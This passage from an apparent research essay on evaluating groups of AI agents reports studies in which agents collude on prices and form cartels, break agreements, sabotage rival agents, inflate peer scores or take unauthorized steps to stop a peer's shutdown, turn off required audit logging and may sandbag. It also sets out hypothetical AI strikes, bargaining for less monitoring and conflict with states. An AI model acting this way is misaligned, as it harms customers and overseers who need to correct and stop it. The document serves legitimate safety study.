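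On ProgramBench, agents had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a compiled copy, without seeing its source code. A team of five reached a score of 0.6 in less than half the time one agent needed. The single agent had the same limit of 1 million tokens as each team member, so the team could use up to five times as many tokens in total. Anthropic attributes the speedup to working in parallel and using more tokens. The test shows what a team can do with a larger total budget, but it can't separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of the extra tokens.

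These tests are a good start, but they measure usefulness to customers. Anthropic says its assessment of catastrophic risk begins with evaluations of individual models. The obvious next step would be to repeat dangerous-capability tests, such as those for breaking into computer systems, with teams of 10 and 100 agents.

OpenAI took a different lesson from the attack on Hugging Face. Its model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when facing a difficult or impossible task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is useful evidence about how one agent tends to behave, but in the real attack the agents also influenced one another. A group version of the test would put the model among agents that were already breaking the rules.

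### How a test can understate a group's ability

How well a group performs in a test depends partly on the tools and structure the assessor gives it. Kim and colleagues used identical, untuned prompts for every model, which made the comparison fair but may have kept some groups from performing as well as they could. A developer or an attacker could spend months improving a group, while an assessor usually has much less time. No single structure was best across the six tasks in the study, so an assessor who tries only one structure may easily pick a poor one.

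A test may also use too few agents. Some group behavior appears only above a certain size, and teams of ten are far smaller than the 10,000 agents that OpenAI used. Stopping a test too early has a similar effect. In the ProgramBench test, the team of five was ahead for much of the run, but the lead agent with subagents finished with the highest score. A shorter time limit would have reversed their ranking.

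Most tests use copies of one model, though real groups may be mixed. *Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (2026), by SinapisAI, a company that builds pools of different models, reports that the company's pool had the highest average score on nine benchmarks and the lowest cost among the methods compared. On Kim and colleagues' web task, however, centralized groups of mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than groups made up only of the stronger model, and decentralized mixed groups scored 2 points higher. Mixing seems to help when the system can tell which model suits which job, so a test of randomly mixed models may miss the benefit.

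A group can score low for a trivial reason, such as one agent's error ruining the work of the rest. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of research on multi-agent systems, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn that the original error then becomes hard to trace. Fixing it could raise the score sharply, so an assessor should read the records of failed attempts before concluding that a group lacks an ability.

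Agents might also hide what they can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Clymer and colleagues worry that AI systems might play down their abilities as larger numbers of them coordinate. They suggest evaluating a random sample of the systems' outputs, which should reveal extreme cases. Coordination overhead can also lower performance as a group grows, so a drop alone doesn't prove sandbagging. It would be more suspicious if agents in the group began to fail at simple steps that the same model handles easily alone.

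### How a test can overstate a group's ability

Unfair comparisons are the most common reason for overstating a group's advantage. The group may have more tokens than its opponent, or the opponent may be poorly set up, like the independent groups whose answers nobody compared. An assessor who counts a problem as solved whenever any member gets it right assumes that the group can always recognize a correct answer, which may not be true. Human help can also inflate a score. To measure what a group could do without people, the assessor has to leave it alone or at least record every intervention.

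Agents that search the web may also find leaked answers to test questions, and a group that reads more pages has more chances to find them. Anthropic scanned its BrowseComp runs for leaked answers and counted any flagged problem as incorrect.

Test conditions are usually easier than real ones. The software in Anthropic's flaw search had no defenders to notice the agents and lock them out. The speeds in the Opus 5 card are calculated from fixed processing rates and leave out queues for computing power, and the costs are calculated as if the system never had to process the same text twice at full price. Ten thousand agents that all need scarce hardware at once might run much more slowly than the calculated speeds.

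Chance can make a group look more or less capable than it is. For software fixing and command-line work, Kim and colleagues used only 20 problems for each combination of model and structure, so the margin of error was about 20 percentage points. Repeating the test reduces the effect of chance, but selecting among the results can increase it. An assessor who tries ten group structures and reports only the best gives the group ten chances at a lucky score. The assessor should then also try ten setups for the single agent, and retest the best of each on new problems.

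## Assessing a group's bargaining power over firms

A group of agents can have leverage over a firm even if the group is no better at any task than its members. Dockworkers can close a port without any new skills if they all stop work on the same morning. Performance tests don't measure this kind of power. Critch and Krueger had it in mind when they suggested that AI systems might bargain collectively with corporations. To measure it, an assessor has to work out what a firm would lose if its agents withheld their work, and whether the agents could use that loss to win concessions.

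### Outside options

An outside option is what a party to a bargain gets if the two sides fail to agree. A party with a good outside option doesn't need the deal much, so it can ask for more. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a formula that makes this precise. Suppose a firm and its agents can produce a total value $V$ together. Without a deal, the firm gets $d_F$ and the agents get $d_A$. The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximizes

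$$(x_F - d_F)(x_A - d_A) \quad \text{where} \quad x_F + x_A = V$$

Here $x_F$ is the firm's share and $x_A$ is the agents' share. Each bracket is what one side gains by agreeing, and the solution makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. If both sides simply want as much as they can get, the product is largest when the gains are equal. Each side then receives its outside option plus half of the surplus:

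$$x_A = d_A + \tfrac{1}{2}(V - d_F - d_A)$$

Suppose a firm earns 100 a year with its agents and 60 without them, while the agents get nothing without a deal. The surplus is 40, so an even split gives the agents 20 and leaves the firm with 80. If the firm finds a replacement that would let it earn 95, the surplus falls to 5 and the agents' share to 2.5, although the agents are as productive as before.

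The agents' share can be money or any concession that costs the firm the same amount, such as extra computing time or lighter monitoring. The formula assumes that both sides know the figures and bargain calmly, so it isn't a forecast. A real firm might refuse on principle to negotiate with software, or might panic and give away far more than 20.

### Why acting together matters

Suppose the firm has 100 agents. It loses 0.1 if one stops working, because the others cover for it, and 40 if they all stop. If the agents bargain separately, each threatening to stop while the other 99 keep working, the losses they threaten total 10. If the firm and the agents split the avoided loss equally, the agents would get 5 in total by bargaining separately and 20 by bargaining together.

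A partial strike is much weaker. If the loss rises between those two figures in proportion to the number of strikers raised to the power 1.3, the firm loses about 16 when half of the agents strike.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, measures how much each member contributes to a coalition. Imagine that the players join one at a time in a random order. A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the total rises when that player joins:

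$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ players, and $v(S)$ is what a coalition $S$ can earn by itself. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ have joined before player $i$.

Suppose a firm can work with two agents, A and B, that do similar work. The firm earns 60 alone, 95 with either agent and 100 with both. The agents earn nothing without the firm. The three players can join in six orders. In one of them, A joins when only the firm is present, and adds 35. In two, A joins last and adds 5. In the other three, A joins before the firm and adds nothing. A's Shapley value is the average over the six orders, (35 + 5 + 5) ÷ 6, or 7.5. If A and B bargain as a single player, they get half of the 40 they add together, which is 20, or 10 each.

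The result is different if the firm needs both agents and gains nothing from having only one.

| | Agents do similar work | Firm needs both agents |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's earnings with no agents | 60 | 60 |
| Firm's earnings with one agent | 95 | 60 |
| Firm's earnings with both agents | 100 | 100 |
| Each agent's share if they bargain separately | 7.5 | 13.3 |
| Each agent's share if they bargain as one | 10 | 10 |

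When the firm needs both agents, each can already threaten the whole 40, so they gain nothing by forming a union. An assessor should therefore look for single indispensable agents as well as large groups of interchangeable ones.

For 100 agents, an exact calculation would need the earnings of about $10^{30}$ coalitions. If the agents do identical work, only their number matters, and 101 figures are enough. Otherwise, the assessor can average over a random sample of the orders in which agents could join. To get the figures, the assessor must switch agents off and record what the firm loses, so the firm must either accept some disruption or have a good simulation of its business.

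### Something to withhold, and no quick substitute

To use bargaining power over a firm, a group of agents would need something to withhold, a way to commit to withholding it, and a shared aim. The firm would also have to lack a quick substitute.

Agents can withhold work. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether several models could set prices for a firm with no competitors. Two of the three runs with Claude 2.1 ended by the sixth round because the model refused ten times in a row to continue. In one refusal, it objected that its advice might take advantage of consumers. The model made no demand, and its refusals gave it no leverage because the researchers could use GPT-4, which had performed better.

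How easily a firm can replace an agent depends on why the agent stopped. As Anthropic points out, people can copy or repurpose an agent at will. If one instance stops because of something in its context, such as a message from another agent, the firm can start a fresh one. If the trained model is the cause, fresh copies will probably stop too, and the firm will need a different model. It may then have to sign a new contract, move its data and test the new agents before relying on them.

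The time it takes to replace the agents affects the bargain. Suppose the replacement that lets the firm earn 95 a year takes a month to install, and the firm earns at a rate of 60 a year until then. Its outside option for the first year is then about 92, and the agents' share is about 4. If installation takes six months, the outside option is 77.5 and the agents' share rises to about 11. A firm that has a tested replacement ready can therefore remove most of its agents' leverage. A government that depends on AI for essential services may find this much harder.

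### Agreements between agents that set prices

The best evidence that agents can act together comes from experiments on collusion in pricing. Collusion is coordination between agents against the interests of the people they serve or of third parties, who in these experiments are customers.

Fish and colleagues had two agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices, but only its own firm's sales. The agents couldn't exchange messages and didn't know that their rival was an AI. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation. Each unit cost 1 to supply. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged 1.92.

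In the original experiments with GPT-4, both firms ended up charging well above the competitive price. One prompt reminded the agents that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, yet the average price was still 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Another prompt, which told them not to do anything that would undermine profitability, produced even higher prices and profits close to a monopolist's. Neither prompt suggested collusion, so a firm could push its agents toward it without meaning to. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profitability prompt in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Profits rose only about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

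Fish and colleagues also examined why the agents kept prices high. In the agents' written plans, they found 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, and about nine in ten expressed a wish to avoid one. To check whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers restarted the experiment from an earlier round and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own that lasted several rounds, so the fear of retaliation was justified. Two agents can therefore keep prices high without agreeing to do so.

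Agents that can communicate make explicit agreements. In Anthropic's pricing game, the sellers used a private channel to set minimum prices. In the first round, one agent warned the others that a price war would hurt everyone's margins and offered to coordinate on who would serve which niche. Anthropic had told each agent to maximize its own profit. That instruction didn't suggest collusion, but the sellers had identical costs and a private channel, which left them little else to discuss.

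Similar results come from other kinds of market. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents selling several goods divided the market among themselves. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes eight-round auctions in which every model tested used a messaging channel to negotiate and enforce price limits, although the prompts did not suggest doing so.

In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and Wang (2025) describe agents that competed for cheap computing time. In four of six trials, some agents formed a coalition and kept the cheap hours for themselves. This is closer to bargaining power than price-fixing, because the coalition controlled something that others needed. But the evidence is weaker. Some trials used prompts that emphasized the agents' personas, which invites role-play, and Huang and colleagues give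 the rate of collusion with such prompts as three in five in one place and one in three in another.

The longest series of tests comes from Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses. Its *Vending-Bench 2* puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in Arena to fix prices. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing when it competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

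Fable 5 also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In the bargaining model, it was trying to worsen the competitor's outside option. An assessor who looks only for agreements would miss this way of gaining power.

Models' tendency to form cartels seems to depend heavily on training. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed it to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and it disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less than earlier models. Fable 5 then formed them often. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported no collusion in four Arena games between those models, although all three deceived their suppliers. Because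 results for one model are a poor guide to the next, an assessor has to repeat the test with each release.

### Keeping an agreement

Agents that agree easily may also break agreements easily. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes an Arena game in which all the models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it immediately cut its own price to $2.14. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 also broke cooperative agreements with its rivals.

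The temptation is easy to calculate. Suppose three sellers offer identical drinks and customers always buy the cheapest. A seller that keeps to the agreement earns 65 cents a bottle on a third of the sales. A seller that cheats earns 64 cents a bottle on all of them, which is nearly three times as much. If the others respond with a price war that leaves no profit for anyone, keeping the agreement pays only if

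$$\frac{0.65/3}{1-\delta} > 0.64$$

where $\delta$ is the chance, after each round, that the game will continue. The condition holds if $\delta$ is above about 0.66. An agent that expects its owner to replace it soon has little reason to care about later rounds. Agents also lack much of what makes people keep their word. As Anthropic notes, they have no good name to protect, nobody to enforce a deal and no colleagues with long memories.

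Fish and colleagues found that restraint could be costly even without an explicit agreement. When one agent was given the prompt about profitability and its rival the prompt about undercutting, the agent that undercut earned more.

Using copies of one model doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic had agents that could talk to one another repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone loses if all of them do so. The agents all settled on the same strategy and then betrayed one another at the same moment, which ruined their scores. The similarity that might help agents start a strike could also lead them all to abandon it at once.

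Unlike a seller that breaks a cartel, an agent that breaks a strike would make no extra money. But developers train agents to finish the tasks they receive, so agents may still be strongly inclined to go back to work.

### Conflict and truces

The best evidence that agents can keep a bargain comes from Anthropic's software conflict, in which three copies of one model sabotaged one another's work. Neither their instructions nor their shared model gave them a common aim. Some disguised their actions, and in some runs all but one eventually gave up. An agent running Mythos Preview considered locking the others out, but worried that this might harm real colleagues.

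The agents tended to reach a truce once they realized that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. In many of these runs, they apologized, removed the harmful programs they had written and asked a person to step in. Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce 98% of the time, but Mythos models often locked out their rivals before negotiating, so Anthropic doesn't think that more capable models are simply more peaceful.

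In several runs, agents running Mythos 5 agreed to hold a tournament to see which version of the software performed best. The agent working in the programming language Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favor its own version. It won, and the losers gave up their claims to the software, even though their users had told them to produce something else.

The tournament raises more concern about bargaining power than the sabotage does, because the agents made a deal among themselves, kept it despite the drawbacks, and put it ahead of their users' instructions. But the deal settled a conflict between agents, and they asked nothing of the firm. Agents that end a conflict by calling in a person also return the decision to people, whereas a strike would require them to hold on to it.

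### Protecting other models

Agents might share the aim of protecting one another. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeats experiments by Potter and colleagues in which a model had to evaluate another AI that it knew might be shut down, or manage the server that stored it. Models sometimes inflated the other AI's score or took unauthorized steps to keep it running. They generally did this more when the records described a good working relationship. Some models refused the task, at times on the grounds that the shutdown was unethical.

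The instructions did not ask for loyalty, and Yang notes in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* that models often protect one another without any explicit incentive. But the researchers described the models' relationship in the scenario, in one condition with a trust score of 9.5 out of 10. A model that reads this just before deciding what happens to the other model may take it as a cue to be loyal.

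A comparison with people casts more doubt on AI solidarity. In *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, the researchers replaced the AI with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across the four models tested, protection of the human did not differ significantly from protection of the AI. The models seem reluctant to harm a colleague of either kind, which is a poor basis for AI systems to unite against people. The tendency also varies a lot. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so.

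A shared aim might also come from training agents to work in teams. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes such training helped cause the coordination in the attack on Hugging Face. The company had trained agents to take orders from an orchestrator, and it thinks this made them more willing to defer to other agents. If agents will drop their own task for one that a group gives them, one agent with a demand might be enough to recruit the rest, even if they didn't share its aim at the outset.

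No group of agents in these experiments demanded anything from the firm that employed it. Researchers could test for this in a simulated company by giving the agents a reason to object to their work and a way to talk to one another. The prompts should not mention unions or strikes, because models' training data contains a great deal about both and the agents might just imitate it. If the agents stopped working, the researchers could offer one of them a better deal to return and see whether the others still refused.

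### Agents' own power and their owners' power

Even if agents learned to act together and keep their agreements, they would still own nothing. A person who walks out of a negotiation may have savings or another job, but an agent usually has neither, so its outside option is close to zero. If the agents in the first example could earn 10 on their own, their share would rise from 20 to 25.

For now, agents seem unlikely to earn much on their own. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon start five real businesses each. Every business had $1,000, a bank account and a way to take payments, and no person was allowed to help. All 15 lost money. Astra lost the least, $89 per business, but sold nothing. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists one business, a printer of same-day funeral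 programs, that made two sales and lost $503. Seventy-seven hours is a very short time to make a new business profitable, and the rules banned cold outreach to customers, so the result is weak evidence of what agents could earn in a year.

A group of AI agents could have bargaining power over a firm without owning property. Strikers don't own the factory, and their leverage comes from what the owner loses while they are out. An agent has no rent to pay, so it might be able to wait longer than a firm that loses money every day. But whoever pays for the computers it runs on can switch it off.

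A stronger objection is that whoever controls the agents has most of the leverage. Suppose one developer supplies all 100 of the firm's agents. It can charge the firm a fee of up to 20 not to withdraw them, and the agents get nothing. When agents fix prices, the extra profit likewise goes to the firms that use them, and those firms also bear the legal risk. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

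An assessor can separate the agents' power from their owner's by asking who can call off a refusal and who would benefit from the concession. The power is the owner's if the owner can end the refusal with one instruction and collects the payment. It is the agents' if they refuse against the owner's orders and would gain something they can use themselves, such as computing time or access to other systems.

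Many cases will fall between these two. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, the answer was no, but agents running an earlier version of GPT-4 had kept prices high in the researchers' experiments. A merchant could therefore profit from collusion without ordering it or knowing about it. Such a merchant owns the gains but has little control over how the agents get them, and might not be able to stop the agents without monitoring that shows what they are doing.

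Thousands of agents serving different users could bargain as a group even if their goals differed, because they would need to agree only on what to ask for. They could all want more computing time or less monitoring, for example, since these are useful for almost any goal. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how AI systems with different goals might cooperate because each expects to get more of what it wants if AI systems gain power together than if people stay in control. The bargaining model supports this reasoning on a smaller scale. In the example with 100 agents, each would get 0.05 by bargaining alone and 0.2 as part of the group.

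Different goals would still make a coalition fragile. An agent that kept working during a strike would share in a general concession, such as lighter monitoring, without taking any risk. The firm could also offer a few agents a separate deal, which might break a coalition whose members have as little loyalty as those of the vending-machine cartels. A firm that wants to limit its agents' leverage would probably spend less if it prepared before any dispute started. It could switch off one agent, then ten, then all of them in a planned exercise, and record how much it loses and how long a substitute takes to start working.

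## Assessing whether states and the public could still stop a group

A state has fewer options than a firm when its AI agents cause trouble. The firm can replace them or, at worst, go out of business, but the state has to keep running hospitals and paying pensions while it looks for another supplier. Nobody can directly test the unstoppability clause of prepotence, but an assessor can find out whether the people in charge of one service could stop the agents that run it, and how much harm stopping them would cause.

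Critch and Krueger warn that "just turn it off" works for many simple machines but may fail for powerful AI. A system may be so embedded in an essential function, such as food distribution, that shutting it down isn't politically viable, or it may use strategies to prevent shutdown. Society's dependence on a system is easier to assess than the system's resistance to shutdown, because an assessor can measure dependence without knowing what the agents would do if threatened with shutdown.

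### Questions about a single service

The assessor first finds out who has the legal authority to switch the agents off and who has the technical means, since these may be different people. For example, a minister might be entitled to order a shutdown that only the supplier's engineers, perhaps in another country, can carry out. The assessor then measures the time from the order until the last agent stops, including copies running elsewhere and jobs that agents have scheduled for later.

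Whether a government can safely stop the agents also depends on what fails when they stop, how long a substitute takes to start, and how much of the normal work it can handle. Suppose people can go without a service for a time $B$ before they suffer serious harm, and an adequate substitute takes a time $R$ to start. A government can stop the agents without serious harm only if $R$ is less than $B$. For ambulance dispatch, $B$ is a few minutes. For business licenses, it may be months.

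Both times can change, so the assessor should repeat the measurements every year to see whether the ability to do without the agents is shrinking. Sienicki and Sienicki note that delegating work is not by itself permanent disempowerment. People may keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement, but a government can lose all three in practice while still formally having them.

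### An invented example

In an invented example, a national benefits agency uses one supplier's agents to decide claims and set payments. The agency's director can order a shutdown, but only the supplier can carry it out, which takes 3 hours on a weekday and 19 hours on a Sunday. The agency's bank could limit the damage without the supplier's help by refusing the agents' payment instructions within minutes. A second supplier would need six months to take over.

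Until then, clerks would have to do the work. The agents make 50,000 decisions each working day. Most confirm payments to existing claimants, so an emergency rule repeating last month's payments would leave only 10,000 urgent decisions a day. A trained clerk can make 25 a day. The agency still has 500 trained clerks, but a fifth of them leave each year and it doesn't replace them.

| Years from now | Trained clerks | Decisions they can make per day | Daily shortfall | People waiting after six months |
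|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 12,500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 400 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 320 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 250,000 |
| 3 | 256 | 6,400 | 3,600 | 450,000 |

Today the agency could manage without the agents, though it would make some wrong payments. In a year it could only just manage without them, and in two years a shutdown would leave a quarter of a million people waiting. This would happen without the agents becoming more capable or any official deciding to make them indispensable.

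A one-afternoon drill would miss the problem, because the backlog takes weeks to build up. The assessor also has to look beyond the agency, because the tax office and the health service might plan to borrow the same clerks. Each plan might work alone, but all three would fail if a fault in a shared model forced the three bodies to stop their agents on the same day. Services that share a model or a supplier therefore need a joint drill.

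Even in the third year, the government could still switch the agents off, so this case is far from prepotence. An assessor should report separately whether people can stop the agents and what they would lose by doing so. Otherwise, assessments could correctly say for years that the agents can be turned off, but miss that fewer and fewer officials would dare to do it.

### Weak measures of dependence

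It is hard to learn any of this from general statistics. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses two figures to show how far the economy has relied on people. Pay for labor had stayed at around 60% of US gross domestic product for over a century, and consumer spending was fairly stable at around 70%. A steep fall in either could be a sign that people were losing economic influence.

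Both figures are weak measures of whether people could stop a group of agents. They cover the whole economy, so they don't measure government, finance or infrastructure separately. They also measure payments, and a cheap system can be indispensable. The software that balances an electricity grid might account for a tiny share of GDP, but most of the rest of GDP depends on it. Labor's share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

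The share of decisions that AI makes in a ministry or a bank would be a better measure, but it would still leave out how long it would take to replace the AI. Two banks might each let agents make 90% of their lending decisions, but if one could return to human staff within a day and the other needed a year, they would face very different risks.

Critch and Krueger suggest tracking people's own abilities, such as numeracy, literacy, attention span and working memory, in case reliance on AI weakens them. They note that much of the research on how technology affects health is observational, which makes it hard to draw policy conclusions. General tests would also miss the skills that matter in an emergency, such as knowing how to run a power station by hand.

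People may lose the skills needed for essential jobs before AI agents take over the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace. A fall in enrollment in training for essential jobs might therefore give an earlier warning than the number of jobs agents already do.

### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

Shutdown plans usually rely on agents stopping when told to. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents that are each corrigible alone can form a group that is not corrigible.

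They start from an earlier model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which one agent is considering an action that might help or harm people. It can act at once, wait for a person to decide, or switch itself off. If the person never made mistakes, the agent would lose nothing by waiting, because the person would allow a good action and block a bad one. With a person who sometimes chooses wrongly, a confident agent may do better by acting. Suppose the agent's estimate of the benefit follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\beta$ measures how error-prone the person is. The agent is willing to wait if

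$$|\mu| \leq \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

When $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the limit is 0.5. An agent that expects a benefit of 0.48 waits for approval, but one that expects 0.55 goes ahead without it.

With several agents, the model uses Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices where no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. A group is corrigible if it is an equilibrium for all the agents to wait, and if there is no equilibrium in which any agent would rather act or switch off than wait.

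In the simplest example, from an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two nations whose AI cyberdefense systems both detect a threat to the world's undersea cables. Each cell of the table lists the payoff to the first nation's system, then the payoff to the second's.

| | Second system acts | Second system waits | Second system is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First system acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
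| **First system waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **First system is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the second system is off, the first gets 5 by waiting and only 4 by acting, so it is corrigible on its own. If both wait, each gets 6 and neither has a reason to change. But if the second system acts, the first gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting. Both systems acting is therefore also an equilibrium, although it is worse for both than waiting. A system that expects its rival to be on does better by acting if it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to act.

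Trust would solve the problem in that example, but Agrawal and colleagues give another in which the agents have no corrigible equilibrium. Two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager oversees both. Each agent expects a gain of 0.48 if only its own campaign runs and a loss of 0.48 if only the other one does. If both run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%.

Either agent would wait if the other were off, since it would expect 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting. With both on, the only equilibrium without random choices is for both to launch without asking. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. The first agent expects to lose 0.10 if both campaigns launch, but 0.18 if it waits while the other launches.

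Corrigibility carries over to a group of any size if the agents' actions are independent, so that their joint value is the sum of their separate values. Small departures from independence can matter. Suppose two agents' actions are worth 0.15 more together than separately. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own action would wait if it were alone. If it knows the other agent will act, it expects its own action to add 0.55, which is over the limit, so it acts too.

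These results come from a mathematical model whose agents can't talk to one another or change their beliefs. Communication might help them agree to wait, or help them mislead one another. The advertising agents were also barely corrigible to begin with. By the same formula, if they were twice as uncertain about the campaigns, each would wait even if it expected the other to launch. Overconfident agents therefore seem the most likely to cause this kind of failure.

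*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) used a two-agent model and found conditions in which an agent becomes more willing to accept supervision as the supervisor becomes less rational, which suggests that intuition is a poor guide here.

A shutdown drill should therefore include all the agents, and testers should give some of them reason to expect that others will ignore the order. A switch that halts every agent at once would help, because no agent could gain by acting while the others wait. In the cyberdefense example, nobody would have such a switch unless the two governments had agreed on one.

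People may also be able to stop a group's bad behavior without stopping the group. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) describes agents that exchanged maintenance and test reports before configuring software. A rule required them to leave audit logging on, but they turned it off in 503 of 2,400 decisions. The researchers identified and removed the messages that had led to these violations, then had the agents decide again. In the 485 cases they retested, the violation rate fell from 98% to 9%, and the share of correct decisions about whether to deploy the software rose from 20% to 79%.

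Simpler ways of choosing the same number of messages left the violation rate at 49% or more. One reason may be that 61% of the violations had redundant causes, so removing one harmful message left others that could produce the same result. The method looks promising where people can read and edit all the messages. It would be less useful against agents that communicate through hidden channels, or that rebuild a channel after someone removes it, as OpenAI's agents did.

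### An economy that doesn't need people

A state could also lose the ability to stop AI systems because the systems no longer depended on people for anything. Critch and Krueger imagine autonomous corporations, companies that run without human staff. Idealistic founders might set them up to make finance, manufacturing or supply chains more efficient or transparent. Other autonomous corporations might then take over mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply the rest with raw materials.

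If some of these companies could together sustain and expand an economy without people, humanity would lose its trade leverage over them. Critch and Krueger say this could make the machine economy as a whole prepotent, and they credit the argument to Alan Turing, who made it in 1951. People's survival might then depend on whether the leading companies limited their pollution and provided something like social assistance, for reasons other than what people could produce in return.

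The companies would then do as well without a deal with people as with one. An assessor could look for early signs of this by tracing an essential product, such as a computer chip, back through its suppliers and marking each step that still needs human workers. The proportion of automated steps matters less than whether any indispensable step still needs people. If machines did 99% of the work but couldn't repair the factories, the people who repaired them would still have a great deal of leverage.

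A group of AI systems wouldn't become prepotent just because people lost their trade leverage over it. People with nothing to sell could still cut a power line or occupy a factory, unless machines guarded these sites or governments had come to depend on what the factory produced. Current evidence also falls far short of this scenario, since all the businesses that agents ran in Andon Labs' test lost money.

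### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process that requires no coordination between AI systems. They argue that modern states serve their citizens largely because they depend on citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and run the administration. This dependence encouraged governments to pay for public education and extend political rights. Even dictators need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government.

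If AI systems did most of this work, citizens might keep the right to vote but lose much of what makes governments respect it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. These governments can become less responsive to the public and can use their wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal.

Each step toward such a state could seem sensible. AI administrators may be cheaper and less corrupt than human ones, and a country that relies on human soldiers may fear falling behind its rivals. Resisting in one area is difficult because companies that profit from AI can spend money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think people might remain prosperous, at least at first, while losing influence. In more extreme scenarios, people can't afford land or energy because AI systems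 can use these resources more profitably.

Rentier states are good evidence that governments pay less attention to people they don't need. But they are weak evidence that a government would become unable to reverse course, because people still rule and police those states. For much of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the government could still force a shutdown but the public could not. An assessor should therefore test the government's power and the public's power separately. Evidence of the public's power includes whether a court, a legislature or a strike could stop a government's agents against the wishes of its leaders.

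*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which people gradually lose influence, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That progress drives the loss of influence, but it might slow if the loss damaged the institutions that train engineers, keep the peace and pay for data centers. This objection would lose its force if AI systems had already taken over the work of these institutions.

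### AI systems that bargain with states

Some AI systems might instead confront a government directly. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers AI systems that have goals that conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would not need to bargain.

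Goldstein suggests that AI systems might first act collectively by going on strike at companies. They could then pool resources for research that benefits them all, and later set up systems of mutual protection and taxation. They might be able to fight a government without having one of their own, for example through an insurgency in a weak state. This sequence is speculative, but an assessor could watch for its early steps well before an open conflict.

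Most conflicts don't end in war, because war destroys things that both sides want. Let $p$ be the AI systems' chance of winning and $d$ the share of the disputed resources that a war would destroy. The AI systems can expect to get $p(1-d)$ of the resources by fighting, and people can expect to get $(1-p)(1-d)$. These add up to $1-d$, so a peaceful deal always leaves an extra $d$ to share. If each side has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy 20% of the resources, each can expect to get 40% of them by fighting. Both sides prefer any deal that gives each of them more than that.

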